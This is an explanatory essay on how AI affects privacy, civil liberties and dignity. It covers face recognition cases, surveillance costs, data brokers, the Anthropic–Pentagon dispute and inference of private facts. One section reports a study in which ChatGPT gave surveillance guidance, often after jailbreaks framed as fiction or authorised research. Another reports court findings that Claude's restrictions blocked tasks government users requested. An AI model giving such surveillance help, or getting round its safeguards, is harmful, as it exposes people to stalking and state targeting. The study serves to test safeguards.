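# Advanced AI and civil liberties, privacy and human dignity: the harms and how they are assessed

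## Privacy, civil liberties and dignity: what each protects

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets governments, companies and private individuals watch people, identify them, infer facts about them and make decisions about them at a scale that once required large staffs. This puts pressure on privacy, on civil liberties such as free speech and fair process, and on human dignity. The three overlap, and in everyday argument people often use one term for all three, but each protects something different, as the case of a Moscow protester shows.

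On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner saying so. Police officers monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in the pictures gave his name, but within two days the police had his name and home address. On 30 August they arrested him at an underground station. He said officers there told him that face recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), found that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom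 of expression.

Those findings rest on different acts. The privacy complaint is that the police saved pictures of Glukhin's face, used software to match it to a name, and then used the software again to locate him. That complaint would stand even if they had then dropped the matter and never fined him. The complaint about expression concerns the arrest and the fine, so it would stand even if an officer who knew Glukhin by sight had arrested him on the platform without using cameras.

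Human dignity is the worth every person has simply as a person, and it rules out treating anyone as a mere thing. On that view, there was something wrong with treating Glukhin as a pattern for machines to find, regardless of what the police learned or how lightly they punished him. Philosophers dispute whether dignity adds anything to privacy and civil liberties. The judges made no finding about dignity, but they quoted European data protection guidance that lists it among the rights that face recognition affects.

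### Accounts of privacy

Philosophers and lawyers have offered three main accounts of what privacy is. Under all three, a stranger who reads someone's diary violates that person's privacy. The accounts differ on whether a person can also violate someone's privacy by compiling facts that were already public. Suppose a running club posts a woman's race times, her church newsletter thanks her for her work at the food bank, a land registry lists her house, a local paper prints a photograph with her in the crowd at a march, and she once reviewed a clinic under her own name. Somebody then gathers all of this onto one page, though none of it is secret and nobody broke into anything to get it.

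In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin described privacy as people's claim to control when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. On this account, whether the compiled page violates the woman's privacy depends on what she is supposed to control. If she is supposed to control only each separate fact, she has little to complain about, because the facts are already public. Russian law at the time of Glukhin's protest contained a similar rule, which permitted the processing of personal data that the person had made public. If she is also supposed to control the combination, she has a complaint, because she never chose to publish a profile. But biographers and reporters regularly combine public facts without permission, and few people think their subjects should have a veto. The account also has trouble with a man who chooses to broadcast his whole life, since he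 has full control but hardly any privacy.

Ruth Gavison's "Privacy and the Limits of Law" (1980) instead treats privacy as *limited access* to a person: how much others know about her, how much attention they pay her and how physically close they can get. The compiled page contains nothing that was inaccessible before, but it greatly reduces the effort of finding it. A stalker or a prospective employer would once have needed days of searching and some luck, and now needs a minute. The woman has lost practical obscurity, the protection that exists when finding or linking information is allowed but takes too much effort. On this account her privacy has shrunk, and one could even estimate by how much. But a loss of privacy isn't necessarily a wrong. A patient loses privacy in the same sense when she undresses for a doctor, and limited access alone doesn't distinguish the doctor's access from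 the stalker's.

*Contextual integrity*, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article and then in *Privacy in Context* (2010), is the view that privacy is respected when information flows by the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Nissenbaum describes a flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidence, sale or legal compulsion. A change in any of these can breach a norm even when the information stays the same. The woman's race times were meant for other runners and the clinic review for other patients, but the compiled page takes each fact out of its setting and gives it to anyone, including employers and people with a grudge against her. She can therefore object to the page even though the facts were never secret. The view can also allow the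 biographer's work, because biography has its own norms.

Critics raise two objections to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The first is that often no settled norm exists. It is hard to say what the norms of a public Telegram channel are, or whether "the street" is a single setting. The second is that norms follow practice. If the police scan crowds every week, people will come to expect it, and the scanning will then fit the norm. Nissenbaum replies that a breach of existing norms only creates a presumption against a new practice. The second step is to ask whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting and wider moral and political values, so a familiar practice can still fail and a new one can pass. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the judgment depend mostly on the second step, where people who disagree about policing will still disagree. Even so, contextual integrity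 deals with the compiled profile better than rival theories do.

In Glukhin's case, the European Court of Human Rights drew on more than one theory of privacy. It treated privacy as control when it described a right to object to the recording, keeping and reproduction of one's image. It also looked at context by considering how the authorities recorded and used the information and what they could learn from it. In the court's view, monitoring a public place by camera without recording does not in itself interfere with private life, but a systematic or permanent record may. Collecting and storing data on a particular person does interfere, even if all of it concerns things done in public, such as joining a demonstration against the government.

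### The civil liberties that AI touches

Civil liberties are freedoms that limit what the state may do to a person. They overlap with privacy, since freedom from arbitrary search protects the home and the phone. They are narrower in one respect, because a supermarket that scans its customers' faces may damage their privacy but, strictly speaking, infringes a civil liberty only once the state becomes involved, for instance by asking for the footage. AI bears on at least these:

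- freedom of expression, when officials use automated monitoring or face recognition to find out who said something;
- freedom of assembly, including protest, when cameras can name the members of a crowd who once had some cover in it;
- freedom of association, when software maps who meets or writes to whom;
- freedom of movement, when a network of cameras lets the police follow one person across a city;
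- freedom of thought, conscience and religion, when visits to a mosque or a history of questions to a chatbot reveal what someone believes;
- freedom from arbitrary search and arrest, when officers stop people because of a computer's alert;
- fair process, which includes the presumption of innocence and a real chance to learn the reasons for a decision and contest it.

A single operation can affect several of these. London's police first used live face recognition in a protest operation on 16 May 2026, when they policed "Unite the Kingdom", a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. The Metropolitan Police said in *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London* that intelligence indicated a threat to public safety from some who might attend. It said the cameras would be in the borough of Camden, in an area that marchers were likely to use, but not on the route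 or at the rally. William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had warned that people misidentified by the system could sue over privacy, freedom of movement and freedom of association, according to Biometric Update's *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR*. The force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), does not name the march, but its only entry for that day is at King's Cross, in Camden. It records an estimated 13,111 faces, a watchlist of 17,314 people, three alerts and three arrests.

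### Violating a right and causing a harm

Reuters reported in *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) that campaigners against the cameras object to police screening large numbers of people with no suspicion of any one of them, which they say undermines the presumption of innocence. That objection applies whether three arrests from some 13,000 faces is a good result or a bad one. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the force and nationally, said that more than three million scans in the year to September 2025 had produced 10 false alerts, that no false alert had ever led to an arrest, and that the system destroys the data from each scan after a brief comparison. Both sides could be correct, because the campaigners are claiming that the scan violates a right, while Chiswick is claiming that it does almost no harm.

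Violating a right means treating someone in a way they have a valid claim against, while harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Many harms violate no right. For example, a man whom cameras correctly identify, and who goes to prison after a fair trial, is much worse off. Rights violations that cause no harm are harder to find, and the usual test case is a secret search. A police officer without a warrant copies the contents of a woman's phone while she sleeps on a train, reads everything, finds nothing of interest, deletes the copy and tells nobody. She never learns of the search, and it has no effect on her life.

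Almost everyone agrees that the officer who read her messages violated her rights. Whether he also harmed her depends on what makes a life go well. If only experience counts, he did not. But if getting what one cares about also counts, and she cares that strangers do not read her messages, then he set back her interests without her knowledge, and legal scholars who classify privacy harms have to decide whether to include her case. Someone who holds that only harm matters can still defend a ban on such searches, because officers sometimes do find things, keep copies and get caught, so allowing the searches in general would do damage. That defense explains why the rule is a good one but does not account for this woman's complaint about this search, which is a strong reason to think that a right protects more than a person's welfare.

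European human rights law supports the woman, at least at the first stage. The European Court of Human Rights treats storing data about someone's private life as an interference, whatever happens to the data afterwards. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applies the same reasoning to faces in guidance that the judges quoted: processing a face interferes with rights even if the system finds no match and deletes the result at once. The state may still be able to justify an interference, and so avoid a violation, by showing that it is lawful, necessary and aimed at a legitimate end. The High Court in London accepted the Metropolitan Police's policy on such grounds in April 2026. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, stressed in its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that signs mark every deployment and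 that this "is not secret surveillance".

Openness also matters because people cannot challenge what they do not know about. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition, and Glukhin could not prove that they had used it on him. The judges inferred that they had from the speed of the identification, the lack of any other explanation and the government's failure to deny it. If the police had identified him but taken no action, he would probably never have known.

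The distinction also affects how the argument will change as the technology improves. The civil liberties group Statewatch, in *England* (2026), concedes that objections based on bias and inaccuracy will persuade fewer people as error rates fall, and relies instead on concerns about autonomy and democratic agency. A perfect system would end wrongful stops, but it would not resolve the concerns of people who object to the identity check itself, and it might make matters worse for them.

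### The technology in plain words

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a template, a list of numbers, and scores how similar two templates are. If the score passes a threshold set by the operator, the software reports a match. *Face verification* compares one face with one template to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. *Face identification* compares a face with many templates to find out whose it is. The person at the passport gate usually knows about the check and takes part in it, while identification needs no cooperation. Identification also involves far more comparisons, each of which could produce an error. At King's Cross, comparing 13,111 faces with 17,314 templates meant about 227 million comparisons. Police can run identification live, on people walking past, or afterwards, on stored pictures. By Glukhin's account, the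 Moscow police did both, first with the Telegram images and then in the underground.

A *language model* is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and draw conclusions from them. Many also handle images and sound. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser and set to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Someone could use an agent to compile the profile of the woman with the race times.

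The privacy risk from a personal fact depends partly on how it entered the AI system. *Training data* is the material a model learned from. A personal fact in it may leave traces throughout the model, may appear in answers to strangers, and is hard to remove afterwards. *Data supplied in use* is whatever a user types or uploads, or an agent looks up, during a task. The model can reason from this data, but the data does not become part of the model unless the company later trains on it. The concern with this data is who keeps the record of the conversation and what the model can infer from it.

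### Measuring errors

A small deployment from the Metropolitan Police log illustrates the statistics. On 3 August 2026, at Cricklewood Broadway, the system scanned about 3,500 faces and compared them with a watchlist of 18,045 people. It raised six alerts, of which officers confirmed five as true and one as false. The log does not record how many people on the watchlist walked past, so this example assumes that ten did.

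| Measure | What it is | At Cricklewood |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the system's positive answers that are right | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Recall | share of true cases that the system finds | 5 of the supposed 10, or 50% |
| False match rate | share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly reports as a match | 1 in about 63 million |
| Base rate | how common the thing looked for is among the people checked | the supposed 10 in 3,500, or 0.29% |

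The police also publish a false alert rate, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces seen. For Cricklewood it is 0.028%, while precision is 83%, meaning that one alert in six pointed at the wrong person. Both figures are correct. The false alert rate measures the risk to a random passer-by, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the precision, which measures how likely a given alert is to be right.

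Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the same cameras, with one false alert for every 3,500 faces, scanned a crowd of 35,000 with only one person on the list, they would produce about ten false alerts and at most one true one. Precision would fall to 9% or less, although the software would be no worse. The false alert rate at Cricklewood was unusually high that day. Over all of 2025, the force counted 12 false alerts in more than three million faces, or about one in 250,000. At that rate, most alerts would be right even where only one person in 35,000 is on the list. Recall can't be checked in this way because the log doesn't record wanted people whom the cameras missed.

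## How AI makes surveillance cheap

Surveillance has four steps: collecting information, reading it, linking it to particular people and acting on it. Collection became cheap long before modern AI. Mobile networks log where phones are, payment companies log purchases, and cameras record the street. The later steps still needed people, and most of the information went unread because their time was too expensive.

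The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, gives two examples of the backlog. The US National Security Agency (NSA) aimed to "collect it all", but when it had to justify its mass collection to Congress after Edward Snowden's leaks, it could point only to a single donation of $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabab. London is full of cameras, but almost nobody watches the footage, even when someone whose bicycle was stolen wants it checked.

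AI now does much of the work of analyzing surveillance data. Suppose an official wants to know who attends meetings at a union hall. There is a plate-reading camera at the corner, a company sells location data from phones, and some members have posted photographs. A clerk would once have needed weeks to go through all this. Software can now read the plates and match faces and phones to names, and a language model can write a paragraph on each person, listing the most frequent attendees first. An AI agent could repeat this every week and alert the official to any new name.

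### What it cost to follow someone

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated how far the cost of tracking one person had fallen. They estimated that an hour of an FBI agent's time cost about $50, including benefits, and assumed that following somebody unnoticed takes a team of five.

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
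|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The saving grows with time, because fitting and removing a GPS device takes four agent-hours whether it stays on the car for a day or a month. Tracking a car by GPS is about 28 times cheaper than following it with five cars over one day, and 770 times cheaper over 28 days.

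These are rough estimates at the prices of the time. They leave out the cost of equipment and, more importantly for AI, the cost of reading the data. Suppose an analyst paid $50 an hour needs four hours to make sense of one person's movements over a month. Getting the phone records of 10,000 people at $30 each would cost $300,000, but reading them would take 40,000 hours and cost $2 million. Reading was therefore the main obstacle to tracking large numbers of people, and AI reduces that cost.

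Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts find a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy when a new surveillance technique is at least ten times cheaper than the one before it. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary, but the rule fits the US Supreme Court's decisions, which allowed police to follow a beeper on public roads and treated 28 days of GPS tracking as a search. Critics can object that the rule equates "police efficiency with unconstitutionality", a phrase from one of those decisions. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome ordinary improvements and object only to radical gains in power that come with no new legal limits.

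The rule has two other weaknesses. It compares each technique only with the previous generation, so two successive eightfold cost reductions would make tracking 64 times cheaper without triggering the rule. It also counts only the cost of acquiring information, so it would not cover an AI system that analyzes records the police already hold.

### Practical obscurity and the cost argument

The woman with the race times lost her "practical obscurity" once finding the facts about her took almost no effort. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a summary of a man's criminal record from journalists, although much of what such summaries contain is already in public files at courthouses and police stations. In the GPS case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), Justice Samuel Alito similarly wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither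 constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The legal scholar Harry Surden argued in 2007 that practical obstacles to getting information work like rights, and that when technology removes them, lawmakers can replace them with legal ones.

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of watching people limited how many of them the authorities watched.
2. AI removes most of that cost.
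3. Legislators and courts have not put another limit in its place.
4. So people lose protection although no rule has changed.

Cost limited surveillance, but some governments were willing to pay. By 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and had an even larger number of informers. The expense did little to protect dissidents there. Practical obscurity mostly protected people who interested the authorities only slightly, which in most countries means nearly everyone.

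AI removes only part of the cost of surveillance. Storing video is still expensive, but software that has read a number plate can discard the picture and keep a line of text. At 200 bytes a line, a million sightings a day would take up 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone.

Accuracy and the staff needed to follow up leads are more serious limits. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent, 2026) describes the NSA's SKYNET programme, which analysed the communication records of 55 million people to estimate who had links to terrorism. If such a system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would produce about 55,000 false leads. Having teams of agents follow them all on foot for one day would cost $330 million at Bankston and Soltani's rates.

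The expense of checking a lead protects people only if officials check before they act. When acting takes little effort, as when an official cancels a visa or adds a name to a list, they can skip the check and leave the person flagged to sort out any mistake. AI removes much of the work of searching but not the work of checking that a lead is right, and practical obscurity shrinks most for people whom officials can penalise easily.

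Lawmakers and judges have partly replaced the limit that cost once placed on surveillance. In *Jones*, all nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search, though they gave different reasons. Governments have done less to restrict data that agencies buy or already hold. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) reports that when the UK government regulates AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules.

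AI can also make a search less intrusive. A detective looking for a white van with a broken tail light once had to watch hours of footage and see everyone who passed. Software could show the detective three clips of white vans and nothing else, which benefits everyone the detective no longer sees. But for about the same price, the same software can list everyone who visited a clinic, so the benefit depends on a rule that limits officers to narrow searches and on someone enforcing it. The software still has to process everyone's image, which European regulators already count as an interference with rights.

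### Systems in use

The American company Flock Safety supplies police forces, towns and homeowners' associations with cameras that photograph passing cars. Software reads each plate and records the car's make and colour, and officers can search sightings from other forces that share their data. A small-town officer can therefore trace a car across several states from a desk. 404 Media, cited by Ball, reported that police used Flock to track a man across state lines to create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis.

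Officers have also used the system for private ends. In Sedgwick, Kansas, the police chief looked up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times over about four months, the *Wichita Eagle* reported in 2024. Five colleagues in five cars would probably not have helped him follow the couple, but he could run the searches alone. The exact numbers are known because the system logs searches, whereas an officer who follows someone on foot may leave no record. But logs help only if someone reads them, and the chief was able to make 228 searches.

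Matthew Cavedon and Laura Bondank-Harmon argue in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (2026) that Flock, which promised to read number plates, has built a system that can track dissenters, and that the law has not caught up. They are more concerned with what police rules may allow than with acts that any force's rules forbid, such as stalking a former partner.

Governments also buy personal data from *data brokers*, companies that gather it from apps, advertisers, shops and public records. US agencies buy this data without a warrant, and whether that is constitutional is disputed. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence concluded that the data had real intelligence value, but also that it included sensitive information about nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular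 person. A broker's file on one person can run to thousands of entries, and few agencies have the staff to read many files of that length. A language model can read them all and can help link anonymous accounts to their owners.

Immigration officials can act on a lead at little expense, because cancelling a visa requires neither a surveillance team nor a criminal trial. According to Privacy International, the US government reportedly used AI in early 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those whom officials regarded as supporters of Hamas, under the label "Catch and Revoke". A student could lose the chance to finish a degree because a sarcastic post was misread. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, software meant to help officers choose whom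 to detain and track who has left the country.

Much less is known about intelligence agencies. The heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in large volumes of data. In 2025 the UK government allocated a further £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology for national security. Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, infers from such statements, leaks and procurement notices that agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It acknowledges that this evidence is fragmentary. The inference seems reasonable because commercial software already performs these tasks, but the evidence does not show how many people the agencies watch or how often the software is wrong.

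### Whether a chatbot will help

Large agencies can hire programmers, but a stalker, an employer or a small police force may not know how to build a surveillance system. Hussain and Vincent tested whether ChatGPT would help such people. They wrote 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals, inferring private facts, writing monitoring software and designing automated systems that act with little human review. Half of the requests were in plain language, and half were *jailbreaks*, worded to get around a model's safeguards, for instance by presenting the task as fiction or authorised research. The researchers used the free public website without logging in, between March and May 2026, and read every answer themselves.

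ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 73 of the 110 overall. Eight of the 22 plain requests that had failed succeeded when repeated with a short jailbreak text in front. Requests for systems that combined several kinds of surveillance succeeded most often, in 11 of 12 cases, followed by requests about physical infrastructure, at 80%. Requests about disinformation and censorship succeeded least often, at 44%. Of the 40 jailbreak answers that gave guidance, 35 neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a less intrusive alternative. Sometimes the model declined a request but then supplied much of the substance.

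These rates do not measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because the researchers chose the requests themselves, built the jailbreaks from techniques that had worked in a pilot, and sent each request once. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model the free website runs, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Some of the requests also have ordinary uses, such as monitoring delivery drivers for fatigue. The experiment had no comparison group using a search engine, so it does not show how much time the answers would save.

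It does show that plainly worded requests often worked, which matters because most people who want to watch someone will not know any jailbreaks. There is also evidence of real use. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool meant to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

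In 2026 the cost argument became part of a dispute between the US military and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept that wording.

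Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI can automatically assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. He wrote that, to the extent that this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. He also said that current AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. As far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

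The Pentagon's case rests partly on democratic accountability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, Congress should decide which surveillance to forbid, and a company should not be able to add its own prohibitions. The case also rests on reliability, since a commander has good reason to want to know in advance which tasks a tool will not do. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. But the court's opinion noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once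 stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both arguments have force, but they partly address different issues. The Pentagon is right that nobody elected Anthropic. But a promise to use AI only lawfully does not address Amodei's complaint, because buying and compiling records on millions of people may well be lawful. A law specifying which compilations of records agencies may make would resolve much of the disagreement over surveillance.

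On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth went further, declaring the company a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The government issued formal decisions on 3 March under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

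Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, blocking the measures before her while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". According to MeriTalk, Lin noted that Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called the company a danger. She also overturned orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though the government won on several more. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

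The Washington case concerned a broader 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation under that law. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers any supplier able to manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

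Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The courts also emphasized different but compatible points about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found that the company had no backdoor access to models already installed in national security systems. The appeals judges replied that the Pentagon cannot use the same version forever and that Anthropic shapes each new one. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, because the cases were about retaliation, fair procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk".

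A company's contract can restrain surveillance only as long as the customer needs that company. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to other AI suppliers. In June Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of the move and was installing systems from OpenAI and Google on classified networks. By September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November, while the request was still pending, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in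 favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026 the designation Lin struck down remains void, while the one under the 2018 law remains in force.

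## Inferring private facts and identifying anonymous people

Most of the records that Amodei warned about include a name or a phone number. People also say a great deal without giving their names, in forum posts, reviews, research interviews and conversations with chatbots, and many are more candid as a result.

Suppose a woman posts on a forum under an invented username. In one comment she grumbles about a junction on her commute where she always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". AI could expose her in three ways:

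- *Memorisation*: a model trained on an old web page that listed her phone number gives the number to a stranger who asks about her. The model is repeating its training data.
- *Attribute inference*: somebody gives a model her comments and asks where she lives. The model answers Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. She never disclosed her city, and the comments need not have been in the training data.
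- *Re-identification*: somebody asks whose account it is, and the model supplies her name.

Memorisation and inference need different remedies. If a company deleted the page with her phone number and retrained its model, the new model could still infer that she lives in Melbourne. Researchers have concentrated on memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or protecting chat transcripts from leaks, while less than 8% dealt with inference, leaks through AI agents or gathering scattered facts about someone.

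### Memorisation and differential privacy

Storing a passage from the training data is sometimes the easiest way for a model to predict it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Carlini's group later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to reproduce text word for word if it appeared many times in the training data.

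The main mathematical defence is *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It compares what a procedure produces from a data set with what it would have produced had one record been missing. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

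Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. Suppose a model trained without the woman's web page has a one in a million chance of producing her phone number by luck. If ε is 1, including the page can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, which is a much weaker guarantee. Versions used for training language models usually add a small term, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare outcomes that break the bound. Engineers achieve the guarantee by capping how much any one record can change the model at each step of training and then adding random noise.

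The protection depends on what counts as a record. If each forum post is a record and the woman wrote 500 of them, the bound for all her posts together is e^(500ε). Even when ε is 0.1, that bound is a 22-digit number, so the guarantee gives her posts as a whole no meaningful protection. Engineers can instead treat everything by one person as a single record, but then they have to know which texts share an author and add more noise, which makes the model less useful.

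Differential privacy also does not prevent the inference from the hook turn. A model can link hook turns to Melbourne because thousands of other people have written about the city's traffic rules, and it could do so without her comments. If her comments were never in the training data, the two probabilities in the formula are equal for her. The guarantee then holds perfectly, but the model still names her city when somebody pastes in her comment. Dwork illustrates this with a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer may raise his premium because of the study, but it would do so whether or not he had taken part, so the increase is not a breach under differential privacy.

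### What models infer from text and pictures

The hook turn example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large test of attribute inference by language models. The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They asked nine models to guess the same attributes from the comments alone. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the human label on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

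The labellers inferred facts about the Reddit users from their comments, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums, but did not ask the users whether the labels were right. The test used only the labels they were fairly sure of, which were 1,066 of a possible 4,160. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the labellers about facts they could infer. The test did not score GPT-4 on the other three quarters or so of the possible facts, for which the comments gave the labellers too little evidence.

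Removing explicit identifiers from the text gave only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, names, organisations, dates and numbers, and GPT-4 still correctly inferred the writer's location about 55% of the time. The tool had left in slang and references to local habits. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports the same weakness in tools that clean up messages to chatbots. These tools delete the name of a city but leave the landmark that identifies it. People who edit their own messages often remove too little because the work is tedious.

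Conversations with chatbots can be more revealing than forum posts. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 80.4% of the demographic and economic facts it inferred and 74.6% of the facts about mental health. One of its first three guesses about mental health was right 95.3% of the time. Accuracy varied a good deal by question, and the first guess about how often a person received social or emotional support was right only 39.6% of the time.

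Models can also be confidently wrong about people who do not fit the usual pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six leading models misjudging writers' ages, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The study used only three texts, all chosen because their style did not match what people expect at the writer's age, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are. It does indicate that a teenager who writes formally is more likely to be mislabeled than one who writes as people expect teenagers to.

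A photograph can reveal where it was taken even after its owner has removed the coordinates the phone stored with it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, assembled 525 outdoor pictures from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the place. Google's Gemini 3 Flash located 25.7% of them to within a kilometre and 58.5% to within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents a picture. General features such as vegetation narrowed the guess to a region, while precise answers tended to depend on small local details. All but 46 of the pictures came from existing collections, some of which the model may have seen in training.

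Accuracy also depends on the kind of picture. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* and found 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media, but poor results on generic street scenes. Shi and colleagues also built a defence that alters a few small details so the picture appears to come from somewhere else. It reduced the share of pictures that Gemini placed within a kilometre of their true location to 3.8%. But the owner has to accept a slightly false photograph, and the defence can't protect pictures already online.

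### Linking an account to a name

Facts that are harmless alone can identify someone when combined. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations, so in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents most people have a combination to themselves. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got about 63%. Sweeney had already used these details from a voter list to find the governor of Massachusetts in hospital data that had no names in it.

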